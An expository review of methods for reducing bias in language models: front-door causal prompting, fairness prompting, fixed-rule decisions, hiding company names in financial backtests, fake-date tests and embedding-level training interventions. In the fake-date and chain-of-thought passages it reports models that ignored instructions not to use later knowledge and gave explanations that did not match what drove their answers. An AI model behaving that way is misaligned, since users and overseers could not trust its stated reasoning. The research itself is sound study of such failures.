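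Li and colleagues tested Ministral-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 on seven reasoning benchmarks, none of which measures social bias, so "debiasing" here means getting more answers right. With GPT-3.5, the sketches scored 84.5% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps, compared with 74.0% for *Causal Prompting*. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they scored 81.5%, compared with 84.2% for *Causal Prompting*. Sketches also sometimes leave out useful detail. When Li and colleagues replaced them with full chains in their own method, accuracy on fact checking rose from 79.5% to 83.2%.

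The size of such gains depends heavily on who runs the comparison. Plain voting with GPT-3.5 scored 80.2% on GSM8K in *Causal Prompting* but 62.0% in Li and colleagues' experiments.

### What the worked examples contribute

The causal graph in these papers has an arrow from the hidden biases U to the prompt X. A model's biases don't cause a user to type a question, though the arrow may fairly describe training text, where the same prejudices shape both questions and answers. Because the user sets the prompt from outside the model, $P(A\mid do(X))$ equals $P(A\mid X)$ by the argument of Janzing and colleagues. This is the model's ordinary behaviour with all its biases, which plain voting already estimates. A correct front-door calculation would therefore reproduce the bias, so any improvement has to come from something else.

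In the conditional version, the algebra leads to the same place. Li and colleagues keep the document $e$ fixed, treat the query as a constant, and drop the average over prompts. By the law of total probability, the rest of the formula is

$$\sum_r P(r\mid X,e)\,P(A\mid r,X,e)=P(A\mid X,e).$$

They also multiply the result by the probability of the document, but this factor is the same for every answer, so it can't change which one scores highest.

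That leaves the worked examples, and a case from Yang and colleagues shows how much they do. A retiree and a high schooler are discussing risky behaviour such as starting fights, and the question is which of them is a risk-taker. The text doesn't say. Six of ten chains chose the high schooler, three declined to answer, and one chose the retiree. The chains formed three clusters:

| Share of chains | Conclusion of the representative chain | "Can't answer" after the worked examples |
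|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Can't answer | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 | The high schooler | 3 of 5 |
| 0.1 | The retiree | 5 of 5 |

If the answers had followed the reasoning, the high schooler would have won with a weight of 0.5. Instead, "can't answer" won with $0.4\times1+0.5\times0.6+0.1\times1=0.8$. The second half of the formula is supposed to measure how a given line of reasoning affects the answer, but these numbers measure how often the examples led the model to abandon that reasoning.

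The correction step is useful, but it teaches by example, much like the counterfactual demonstrations of Zhou and colleagues. It can also lower accuracy, as Llama-3's results showed when *Causal Prompting* applied it to every classification question and accuracy dropped sharply. The wrong and corrected reasoning chains in the examples usually had opposite labels, and the model apparently learned to reverse right answers as well.

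The comparison on BBQ therefore gives the new method an advantage. Its examples come from BBQ itself and use the official answers, whereas the competing prompts, as Yang and colleagues describe them, contain no examples. Every prompt also began with an instruction never to refuse. Under the simpler methods, that may have made the model less likely to choose "can't answer", which is the right choice for every ambiguous question. The new method's worked examples showed the model that this choice was acceptable. A fair test would give plain voting the same examples.

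The paper's formula and pseudocode define the final vote differently, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method. The formula weights answers by cluster size, while the pseudocode weights them by how common each answer was in the first round. Both versions pick "can't answer" in the retiree example, but the pseudocode gives the model's original, possibly biased vote more influence.

### When the reasoning itself is biased

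Even if the causal graph were right, the method would still require that the hidden biases not affect the reasoning, but they do in Yang and colleagues' own example. The chains of reasoning about the receptionists fell into three clusters. Those in the first point out that the text contains no evidence. The representative chain of the second cites racist stereotypes about crime and concludes that the Black receptionist "must be responsible". The representative chain of the third reaches the same conclusion because security staff were talking to someone whom people might view with suspicion.

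The formula takes the shares of the clusters as it finds them. If the first and last clusters in the invented example trade places, so that one chain in ten notes the missing evidence and six argue from the stereotype, the probability of "can't tell" falls from 0.71 to

$$0.1\times0.9+0.3\times0.5+0.6\times0.2=0.36.$$

*Causal Prompting* acknowledges that bias may reach the reasoning, but argues that models tend to start correctly and go wrong in the last step, and that a variety of clusters prevents any one biased line of reasoning from dominating. However, the stereotyped chains about the receptionists go wrong well before the last step, and variety doesn't help if most of the clusters share the stereotype.

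The answer must also depend on the written reasoning. A model might produce reasoning that only justifies an answer already determined by the prompt, in which case the prompt affects the answer by a route that bypasses R. *Causal Prompting* cites earlier research that found answers that did not follow from the reasoning chains before them. Li and colleagues cite a study in which subtle cues in the prompt led models to write plausible reasoning for wrong answers, with accuracy falling by as much as 36%. Both papers use these findings to show that models are biased, but the findings also undermine the assumption that the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning.

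Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks via Information-Gain Guided Front-Door Adjustment*, accept the objection that a biased model writes biased chains. As the mediator, they use sentences from the document the question is about. A helper model scores each sentence $s$ by its *information gain*, which is how much more predictable the question $q$ becomes after the helper has read the sentence:

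$$IG(q,s)=\log_2 p(q\mid s)-\log_2 p(q).$$

Before scoring, a language model splits complicated questions and sentences into simple ones. The prompt then presents the top-scoring 7% of sentences for each simple question as the main material and the rest as background. The main model writes five chains of reasoning, and the most common answer becomes the final one. The scoring requires output probabilities, so Miao and colleagues used the open-weight Qwen3-8B to do it when the main model was GPT-4o mini.

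Averaged over four question-answering datasets, GPT-4o mini's exact-match score was 45.5% with plain voting, 45.4% with *Causal Prompting* and 47.3% with the selected sentences. *Causal Prompting* was also within 0.4 points of plain voting on both open-weight models tested. All three papers that test *Causal Prompting* use HotpotQA. On that dataset, the method's advantage over plain voting was 16.6 points in the original paper and 2.3 in Li and colleagues' rerun, both with GPT-3.5, and 0.7 in Miao and colleagues' test of GPT-4o mini. Their settings differed, but a user should not count on the original figure.

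The selection of sentences seems to matter. When Miao and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 49.8% to 47.6%, slightly below plain voting. Their theoretical argument proves little, because it derives that the mediator is less biased from the assumption that the mediator reduces bias. The procedure also ends by using chains again, when the model reasons about the selected sentences with the same weights as before.

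Highlighting the relevant sentences mainly protects a model from distraction in long documents. It doesn't help with the question about the receptionists, because no sentence in the text contains the answer. For the sentence about Bill Gates and Building 99, it would highlight the sentence that contains the name.

### Bias as selection

In *Prompting Fairness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute social bias to the way training examples are selected, without assuming a hidden common cause. Two diseases may be unrelated in the general population, but suppose a hospital admits only people with symptoms of at least one. Among its patients, those without the first disease must have the second, so the two look related. Similarly, if writers mention male chief executives and female secretaries more often than the reverse, this selection creates an association between gender and job in the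 training text that can mislead a model.

In this account, a prompt is not a causal intervention, because a user cannot set the model's internal representations to chosen values. It acts as a further selection, which can weaken or cancel the associations left by the first. Li and colleagues derive three instructions from this idea:

- Rely on a fact that doesn't involve the social category.
- Assume a balanced world, for example one in which men and women are equally common among drivers and among teachers.
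- Do not use information about gender.

They prove that the model's decision is independent of the social category if all the instructions fully succeed. But success means that certain internal representations become independent of the category, which someone with text-only access can't check. The proof also has a gap. It shows that each of the two representations feeding into the decision is independent of the category, but the decision could still depend on the category through their combination. For example, the result of one fair coin flip gives no information about whether two flips match, but the two results together determine it.

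The practical method is more convincing than the theorem. In one example, a driver gives a teacher a lift, "but she had an accident on the way", and the model has to say who "she" is. The user first asks, without using the pronoun, whether the driver or the teacher is more likely to have had the accident. The user then puts the model's answer in the prompt before the original question, along with the assumption that men and women are equally likely to hold either job. This takes two calls, or three if a model rewrites the question.

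Li and colleagues tested the method on WinoBias, a set of such sentences in which the pronoun either fits or contradicts the gender stereotype for the job. On the harder half, GPT-4 got 98.0% right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and 82.5% when it didn't. With the method, it got 96.7% and 94.6%. The gap between the two shrank even more for Claude 2, from 24.6 points to 1.1, but mainly because its accuracy on the stereotypical sentences fell from 92.1% to 75.2%.

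Giving the model a relevant fact, the answer to the neutral question, helped far more than telling it what to assume about gender. Without any remedy, GPT-4 answered the neutral question correctly but got the anti-stereotypical sentence wrong in 26.9% of cases. Telling it to assume balanced jobs barely changed this rate (25.8%), while the neutral answer alone reduced it to 5.3% and the two together to 1.8%.

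For BBQ, the user replaces the descriptions of the two people with "Person X" and "Person Y", asks the model the question, and adds its answer to the original prompt with an instruction to ignore the social category. On questions whose text settles the answer, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 68.4% to 97.6% for socio-economic status and from 74.2% to 97.7% for religion. When GPT-4 was given eight worked examples instead, its accuracy was 87.2% and 93.0%. Li and colleagues didn't report results for BBQ's ambiguous questions. The method also needs a description that the user can find and replace, so it doesn't help with a cover letter whose style reveals the applicant's background.

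### Letting a fixed rule decide

A user can also have the model fill in a form about the text, then have an ordinary program make the decision by applying a fixed rule to the entries. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) measures how often irrelevant changes to a case, such as a different name, flip the decision. It finds fewer flips with this method.

Consider a loan application. The model might extract the applicant's income, the monthly repayment and the number of missed payments in the past year. The program approves the loan if income is at least three times the repayment and there were no missed payments. The applicant's name and writing style can affect the result only by changing one of the three entries. If $F$ stands for the entries and $D$ for the decision, then for any change to the text that should not matter,

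$$P(D\text{ changes})\le P(F\text{ changes}),$$

because the same entries always produce the same decision.

This meets the first condition of front-door adjustment by construction, which a chain of thought can't guarantee. The program never receives the text, so the text can affect the decision only through the entries. The model could still misread the text because of a bias, but the user can test for this by swapping the name and comparing the entries one by one, without knowing in advance which bias to look for.

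Evidence from newer models supports this division of labour. In Wang and Song's tests, a famous name never overrode the facts stated in a text, but Elbouanani and colleagues found that names still shifted judgements.

The approach works less well when the form itself asks for a judgement. A hiring rule might need a score for "communication skills", and a model that infers an applicant's background from their writing style could let that background influence the score. The rule can also be unfair, for instance if it penalises applicants from certain postcodes, and that unfairness will then apply to every case. A bank can usually say what makes a borrower reliable, but some tasks have no rule to write down, such as working out whether "she" in a sentence refers to the driver or the teacher.

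## What hiding a name loses and what it fails to hide

A fixed rule can decide a loan application because the relevant facts fit on a form. Finance researchers often ask language models for judgements that are harder to reduce to a rule, such as whether a headline is good news for a company's shares. They test these judgements with a *backtest*, in which they show a model old headlines, make imaginary trades based on its answers, and calculate what the trades would have earned. But the model may have learned in training what happened to the company next. Many researchers therefore hide the company's name, and some have measured what this loses and how often it fails.

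### The case for hiding names

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, distinguish two effects of a company's name. *Look-ahead bias* occurs when the model uses training data about what the share price did after the headline appeared. The *distraction effect* occurs when general information about the company interferes with the model's reading of the headline. In their example, the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neither good nor bad news. A model might label it bad if it had learned of Google's poor results for that quarter, or good if it had learned only that Google did well in 2019. Either label would be entity bias. Look-ahead bias should make a backtest look too profitable, whereas distraction could raise or lower the measured profit.

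Glasserman and Lin replaced each company's name with "Blahblahblah". They also replaced up to 20 of its products and services, since "new iPhone" would identify Apple. GPT-3.5 then rated each headline as good, bad or uncertain. A simulated portfolio bought shares in companies with headlines rated good, bet against those with headlines rated bad, and closed every position after one trading period. The table shows the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a per cent). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if hiding names had no effect.

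| Headlines | Period | With names | Names hidden | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Within training (2015 to September 2021) | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, large companies | Within training | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Collected from the web | After training (October 2021 to 2022) | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, large companies | After training | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

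Within the training period, the portfolio earned more when GPT-3.5 could not see the names. Memory of later prices should have had the opposite effect, so Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction hurt returns more than look-ahead bias helped them. For the web headlines, GPT-3.5 was wrong less often with names (17.6% of headlines, against 39.0% without), but its mistakes cost more. The average loss was 242 basis points when the named headline led to a bad trade and the masked one to no trade, and 97 in the reverse case. After the training period, the evidence for hiding names is weak, because the two differences have opposite signs and neither is significant at the 5% level.

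Masking also left clues to the hidden company's identity. Glasserman and Lin hid only the company whose shares GPT-3.5 was rating, so a headline about Pfizer buying Allergan for 160 billion dollars still named Pfizer. In another headline, the masking removed "Xbox" but left the name of the Microsoft game "Halo Infinite".

Engelberg and colleagues developed a more thorough procedure called *entity neutering*. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, apply it in four steps:

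1. A model replaces names and other identifying terms with placeholders.
2. An independent model tries to name the company and the date. If it gets neither, the text is finished.
3. Otherwise, the first model paraphrases the text to remove recognisable phrases.
4. The independent model tries again. If it succeeds, a new round begins with stricter masking, up to a limit of three rounds.

After Engelberg and colleagues applied their procedure to more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models identified the companies no more often than chance. Among articles whose companies the models couldn't identify, the sentiment of the original and neutered texts agreed more than 90% of the time, and both predicted returns about equally well. On this evidence, hiding a company's identity loses very little information.

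### What disappears with the name

Wu and colleagues argue that hiding a name can remove a good deal of useful information. Suppose a company announces that it will lay off 10,000 employees. For a struggling retailer this suggests deeper trouble, but for a very profitable technology company it may be a sign of disciplined cost control. After anonymisation, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees". Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem with text-davinci-003, whose F1 nearly halved when they left their placeholders undefined.

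To describe the loss, Wu and colleagues compare two scores that a model gives the same document: $R$ from the raw text and $A$ from the anonymised text. They rescale both to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and write

$$A=\rho R+u,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores. The anonymised score is thus a shrunken copy of the raw score plus an error $u$ that is peculiar to the document. If the raw score already contains everything useful in the anonymised one, two things follow. A rise of one unit in $A$ predicts only $\rho$ times as much change in the outcome as a rise of one unit in $R$, and $A$ explains only $\rho^2$ times as much of the variation. Wu and colleagues measured a $\rho$ of about 0.90, which sounds reassuring but implies a loss of almost a fifth of the explanatory power.

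Wu and colleagues tested this on 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's results with investors. All the calls took place between November 2023 and December 2024, after GPT-4o mini's training data ended, so that data could hardly have included the outcomes. The model estimated how likely the rating agency S&P was to downgrade the company's credit within twelve months. A one-standard-deviation rise in the raw score, based on the unaltered text, was associated with a 6.1-point rise in the probability of an actual downgrade. The figure was 4.7 points when a standard name-recognition program had masked the text, and 4.9 after entity neutering. When the raw score and an anonymised score were put into the same regression, the raw score remained a strong predictor and the anonymised one added no detectable predictive power.

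The raw score also predicted downgrades no better for calls from the year before the cutoff, so the masks had little apparent look-ahead bias to remove. Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference between raw and anonymised results as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. That limit is loose if the difference also includes the effect of lost information, and it may not be a limit at all if the masked text still reveals the company.

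When Wu and colleagues used sentiment in recent news headlines to predict returns, raw text also worked better than masked text, which seems to contradict Glasserman and Lin. But the studies used different models, and Glasserman and Lin left the numbers in the headlines, whereas Wu and colleagues masked numbers, dates and places along with the names.

When Wu and colleagues restored only the numbers and dates to the calls, the figure rose from 4.7 points to 5.8, close to the 6.1 for the raw text. Restoring only the names of people and organisations also gave 5.8, while restoring only places gave 4.9. So a user who hides the names but keeps the numbers may lose fairly little, at least in this task, but an exact revenue figure can identify a company almost as well as its name.

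### Lost evidence and altered readings

To see what the model did differently with masked text, Wu and colleagues then asked it to score ten credit-risk factors from S&P's method, including liquidity and competitive position, and to support each score with an exact quotation. They compared the quotations from the raw and masked versions and distinguished two kinds of change. In *evidence displacement*, the model drops the original quotation or replaces it with a different passage. In *interpretive distortion*, the model cites the same passage but draws a different conclusion.

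Even where the model still found evidence to cite, it often quoted different passages after masking. It reported evidence on competitive position almost as often as before, but kept only 34% of its original quotations after the standard masking and 30% after the neutering. Some of this switching may be ordinary variation, since a model can choose different quotations when asked twice about the same text. Masking also made the model's assessments more pessimistic, with average risk scores for cash flow, capital structure, financial policy and liquidity rising by three to four percentage points under the standard masking.

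To divide the loss between the two kinds of change, Wu and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in downgrades four combined scores could explain. One used the original evidence and readings, one changed only the evidence, one changed only the readings, and one changed both. Writing $V$ for the explained share of variation, the contribution of displaced evidence is

$$\phi_D=\tfrac12\bigl[(V_{\text{raw}}-V_{\text{evidence}})+(V_{\text{readings}}-V_{\text{both}})\bigr].$$

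This averages the damage that new evidence does under the original readings and under the altered ones. Displaced evidence accounted for about 41% of the loss with either masking method, and altered readings accounted for the other 59%. A user who checks only whether the important sentences survived masking would miss the larger part of the loss.

### The anonymization gap

Some documents suffer more than others. Wu and colleagues measure this with the *anonymization gap*,

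$$\mathrm{Gap}=\left|\frac{A}{\rho}-R\right|.$$

Dividing $A$ by $\rho$ undoes the average shrinkage, so the gap that remains is the document's own error. For example, if $\rho$ is 0.9 and a document's raw score is 1, an anonymised score of 0.9 gives a gap of 0, and an anonymised score of 0 gives a gap of 1.

Suppose that these errors are as likely to be positive as negative and have nothing to do with the raw score. Among documents with a gap of $g$, a rise of one unit in the anonymised score then predicts a change in the outcome of

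$$b(g)=\frac{\beta}{\rho(1+g^2)},$$

where $\beta$ is the corresponding figure for the raw score. The error makes the anonymised score vary more without making it any more closely related to the outcome. At a gap of 1, the score has half the predictive effect that it has at a gap of zero. The real data showed the same tendency. When the gap was one standard deviation larger than average, the predictive effect was about 37% smaller with the standard masking and 24% smaller with neutering.

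Anyone with both scores can calculate the gap before knowing which companies are downgraded. But the gap measures only how much the scores disagree. If the documents date from the training period, the raw score may contain look-ahead bias, and a large gap could mean that masking removed that bias.

### Recognising what the mask hides

A masked text can lose useful evidence and still reveal whom it is about, much as the name of a college can reveal a job applicant's race. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o a statement by the head of the furniture company Ethan Allen after neutering removed its names, numbers, places and dates. The remaining text was mostly generic business language, with a few details such as a change in the tax laws, a large order of new products and the locations of "design centers". GPT-4o correctly named the company, the quarter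 and the year.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (November 2026), a study of trading models, gave each model masked news and asked it to pick the company from four of similar size in the same sector. Commercial models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases. Choosing only by how much news each company had would have scored 28%.

Dates are also hard to hide. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, built ConsumerSim, which forecasts a monthly index of American consumer confidence by having a language model simulate households reacting to economic news. When they gave the model, gpt-6-luna, calendar dates, it reproduced past values of the index almost exactly, so they removed the dates. The model still identified the exact month in 81% of queries from the remaining prices, interest rates and headlines.

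*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) hid identities far more successfully. Its benchmark lets language models trade the 300 Chinese shares in the CSI300 index using only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. It replaces share codes and dates with aliases in the prompt and in every result from the model's research tools. The aliases change between runs but stay the same within each run, so the model can keep track of its holdings. Zhu and colleagues gave ten leading models the masked data and asked them to identify the share and the date. No model identified both more than 1.5% of the time.

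| Test | What the model saw | What it had to identify | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Neutered statements from calls within the training period | Company | 100% for Apple; 65.8% for large companies, 30.9% for small ones |
| Wu and colleagues, standard masking | Transcripts from after the cutoff | Company | 66.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, neutering | Transcripts from after the cutoff | Company | 9.0% |
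| *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* | Masked news | Company, out of four | 62% to 74% for commercial models |
| Lin and colleagues | Undated economic data and headlines | Month | 81% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Figures based on prices and volumes | Share (five guesses) and date (within seven trading days) | 1.5% at most |

The kind of material probably explains much of the variation. Many articles mention an interest rate, a petrol price and a political event together, which ties the combination to one month. Few people write down a share's volatility and its return over the previous 20 days, so a model has had little chance to learn which company and date the figures belong to. Zhu and colleagues got this protection by leaving out all news and company reports, which someone who wants a model to read documents can't do.

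The 1.5% figure counts only answers that get both the stock and the date right. The best model had the correct stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for five random guesses out of 300. Masking therefore hides the stock's identity a little less well than the 1.5% suggests.

Neutering seems to work well in one study and badly in another, but the studies used different kinds of text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used statements that could have been in GPT-4o's training data, while Wu and colleagues used calls that took place too late to be in it. Wu and colleagues also measured recognition with the smaller GPT-4o mini, the same model that had masked the texts. It may miss the same clues when guessing as it did when masking, so a different model might have recognised more companies.

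Masks that cover only names and obvious identifiers are still in use. In *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), a language model masks the company's name, its ticker and the analyst's target price in analysts' reports, but leaves the other forecasts and the narrative intact. One excerpt mentions "the GTC", Nvidia's developer conference.

### Recognising an entity and using the memory

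A model can recognise a masked company without its memory of that company affecting the answer. To show that a mask has failed in practice, a researcher therefore needs evidence of both recognition and an effect on the answer.

Lin and colleagues looked for such evidence in two ways. They reasoned that forecasts based on recalled values would repeat the errors in those values. If gpt-6-luna's recalled value of the index for some month was three points too high, a forecast that relied on it should also be too high. They therefore regressed ConsumerSim's forecasts on the actual change in the index and the model's recall error. Forecasts that copied the recalled value would give the recall error a coefficient of 1. The estimate was −0.13 with a standard error of 0.12, which is compatible with no influence and rules out wholesale copying.

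Their other test compared ConsumerSim with a forecast that repeats the previous month's index. If ConsumerSim relied on memory, its advantage should be largest in the months when the model recalls the index most accurately. But in the 67 months that gpt-6-luna recalled to within one point, the two had similar typical errors (3.48 and 3.44). In the other 80 months, ConsumerSim's error was 3.85, compared with 4.73 for the repeated index. This evidence against reliance on memory is weaker than it seems, because those 80 months include any that the model missed by slightly more than a point. Its estimates missed by only 2.2 points on average over all months, so they were often roughly right in those 80 months too.

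Zhu and colleagues found that a visible name can change a model's explanations while hardly changing its results. With real share codes, Step-3.5-Flash's explanation for buying Kweichow Moutai called it a "liquor leader", although the data contained nothing about the company's business. With aliases, its explanations included only figures such as returns and volatility. With identifiers but no market data, it traded on the real codes and lost 0.16%, but held cash with aliases. When it could research the market with tools, however, its median return was −2.11% with real identifiers and −1.83% with masked ones. Different trades can produce similar returns, so this doesn't prove the names had no effect on its decisions.

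In other tasks, memory does seem to reach the answer. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, first measure how strongly a model remembers an outcome. They give it a company's name, ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day or whether it doesn't know. Their measure, *Lookahead Propensity*, is the probability that the model commits to a direction:

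$$\mathrm{LAP}=P_{\text{up}}+P_{\text{down}}.$$

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to produce drug ingredients, and its shares soared the next day. The open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up" when given only the name, ticker and date.

Gao and colleagues then test whether the model's forecasts from headlines are more accurate where its memory is stronger. With $\hat\mu$ for the forecast and $Y$ for the outcome, they estimate

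$$Y=a+b\hat\mu+c\,\mathrm{LAP}+d\,(\hat\mu\times\mathrm{LAP})+e.$$

A positive $d$ suggests that memory contributes to the forecast. For share prices, an increase of one standard deviation in LAP made the forecast's predictive effect about 32% larger. For forecasts of companies' investment from earnings calls, the figure was about 12%. Neither effect was statistically significant for data from after the training cutoff. Gao and colleagues expected this, but LAP is almost zero in that data, so there is little variation with which to detect any effect.

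Memory may have mattered here and not in ConsumerSim because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. Gao and colleagues' headlines named the company, and the remembered price movement was the answer. ConsumerSim's households compare two undated descriptions of the economy and report whether their views have changed, so a remembered index value is less directly useful.

### Telling the model to ignore what came later

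Instructing the model not to use later knowledge would take less work than masking. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only what was known before the end of 2010 and asked it about American economic growth. When the restriction appeared only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, GPT-4o correctly judged whether growth exceeded 2.5% for 98.0% of the quarters after 2010, no worse than its 97.6% for the quarters up to 2010. When the user's message repeated the restriction, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 69.2% of the rest right.

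Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that the second result could equally come from a model following the instruction or from one that has memorized the figures and is imitating someone who doesn't know them. Outputs alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because nobody can observe what the same model would have answered if its training had stopped in 2010.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, avoid this problem by checking whether a model's forecasts are consistent with its instructions. Their swap test changes the current date given in the prompt. One prompt tells the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the statistics supplied. It gives the current date as 15 May 2005, reports an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%, and asks for the interest rate a year later. The other prompt contains the same instruction and statistics but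 gives the current date as February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts in both cases.

Eliseev and Seleznev did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. The open-weight models Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed for interest rates, inflation and growth. Given the statistics for November 2008, they usually identified the start of a recession when the prompt included the real date, but put more emphasis on inflation when it included the fake one. Kimi-K2's explanations often cited events from after the November 2005 cutoff, such as the cuts in interest rates, so readers could see that it had not followed the instruction. DeepSeek-V3.1 mentioned such events less consistently, and its explanations often looked sound until Eliseev and Seleznev compared them with those for the fake date.

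In a second version, the cutoff is the forecast date itself, so the model is allowed to use what people knew at the time. A difference between the results for real and fake dates could then come from knowledge of the future or from legitimate knowledge of the period. Eliseev and Seleznev call the latter *context bias*, because a model forecasting the real future will have much less information about its present than about 2005. All three models also failed this version.

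A failed test doesn't prove that a model used later knowledge, since the date itself might influence the forecast for some other reason. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff to August 2025, near the models' release, and moved only the forecast date, as far as 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had between real and fake dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts did vary with the month, but the model still failed the test when both dates fell in the same month of the year. A passed test wouldn't prove that a model made no use of later knowledge, because that knowledge could affect both forecasts equally.

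### Checking a mask through an interface

A user with text-only access can test for both failures, preferably on a sample before masking a whole archive. Some tasks need no mask against later knowledge. To identify them, Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether knowing what happened afterwards would change an analyst's answer. It wouldn't change the answer if the task were to copy a reported revenue figure, but it could if the task were to judge which risks in a 2007 earnings call were important.

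To look for leaks, the user can show masked texts to several models, including one that took no part in the masking, and ask them to name the company and date. Offering a few candidates makes success easier to measure if the wrong ones are plausible. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, a guess based only on the amount of news scored 36% when the wrong companies were random and 28% when they matched the right one in news activity. If the models fail to identify the company, this shows only that the mask works against the clues and models the user tried.

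If the models do recognise it, the next step is to check whether the memory affects their answers. Gao and colleagues read LAP from output probabilities, but a user who can't see those can ask the model the recall question twenty times and count how often it commits to a direction. False memories are particularly informative. If a model falsely remembers that a share fell, and its ratings of masked news about that company are also too negative, the memory is probably affecting the ratings. Correct memories are less useful because a good reading of the text would often lead to the same answer.

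To measure how much information masking removes, the user needs texts with known answers, ideally from after the model's training. The user runs each text with the name, with the full mask, and with a lighter mask that keeps the numbers, then compares the accuracy. If the model does no better than guessing on a masked version, the user can't tell whether it lacks the skill or the mask removed information it needed. Recent texts prevent the model from using memory of later events, but a famous name can still distract it, so the masked answers need to be compared with the correct answers rather than the unmasked ones.

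When nobody knows the correct answers yet, the user can at least use the anonymization gap to choose which documents a person should read. This requires numerical scores for the raw and anonymized versions of each document. The user should also score some raw texts twice to measure how much the model's scores vary on the same text. Asking for a supporting quotation with each score helps show whether the mask removed a passage or changed how the model interpreted it.

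## Training-time interventions on open-weight models

A user who hides names has to edit and check every new text. Someone who has a model's weights can instead train it to respond differently to names, and the change applies to every later text. Most of these training-time interventions remove or blur the names in the training examples. Like the placeholder method, they lose the useful information in a name along with the misleading information.

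### Masking, substitution and subtraction

Suppose a developer is training a model to name the relation between two entities, and one training sentence is "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99". *Entity masking* replaces both names with special tokens, both during training and when the model is used. The model then can't learn to associate Gates with "founder", but it also can't tell a company from a city unless the token includes the entity's type, as [subj-person] does.

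*Entity substitution* replaces names in the training sentences with random names of the same type, for example "Dolly Parton went to Nestlé Building 99". This preserves the type but discards all more specific information, such as that Gates is in business and Parton is a singer. The model also learns from odd combinations that are rare in real texts.

*Subtraction*, as in a method called CoRE, leaves the training sentences alone. The trained model scores each possible relation $y$ from the whole sentence $x$ and again from the names $e$ alone. A program then subtracts part of the names-only score:

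$$s(y)=f(y\mid x)-\lambda f(y\mid e).$$

In an invented example, the whole sentence gives "founder" a score of 4 and "visitor" 3, while the names alone give them 3 and 0. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the subtraction leaves "visitor" with 3 and "founder" with 2.5, so "visitor" ranks higher. But the names are also valid evidence that the relation is one a person can have with a company, and the subtraction removes part of that evidence too.

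### The convex hull method

Wang and colleagues blur each name instead of removing it. They treat each embedding in the model's input layer as a point in space. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. On a flat board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. The method has three steps:

1. For each name, find the $k$ nearest embeddings.
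2. During training, replace the name's embedding with a random point in the convex hull of the original and its neighbours.
3. When the trained model is in use, replace the name's embedding with the centre of the hull.

Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but this invented example uses two, which measure how strongly a name suggests Microsoft and how strongly it suggests a businessperson. Gates is at (10, 8), Steve Jobs at (0, 8), Jeff Bezos at (1, 9) and Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, at (1, 7). In one training step, the random weights might be 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives the point (5.3, 8.1). At the average of the four corners, (3, 8), the model still receives the full signal for "businessperson" but less than a third of the signal for "Microsoft".

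In a prompt, the placeholder with its list of similar names corresponds to this centre. One objection to the causal argument for both was that averaging inputs differs from averaging answers. The training weakens this objection because, if the model learns to give the same answer everywhere in the hull, the answer at the centre equals the average answer.

The picture of Gates among other founders is somewhat idealised. Wang and colleagues used models that have embeddings only for the pieces of a name, so they built a separate hull for each piece. The nearest neighbours of "Gates" may then include "gate" or "doors", and those of "Bill" may be other first names.

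### Results with three neighbours

Wang and colleagues trained two small models, RoBERTa on relation extraction and SpanBERT on reading comprehension. They tested both on ordinary texts and on texts where other names replaced the entities or the answers. The table shows the average of three runs, as F1 for relation extraction and exact match for reading comprehension.

| Method | Relations, ordinary | Relations, altered | Reading, ordinary | Reading, altered |
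|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Masking | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Random substitution | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Subtraction | 71.3 | 61.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Convex hull, $k=3$ | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

Masking lowered the score on ordinary relation extraction by almost ten points and did not raise it on altered texts. Subtraction did no better on altered texts, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because it was designed for data in which every relation is equally common, and Wang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using ordinary texts.

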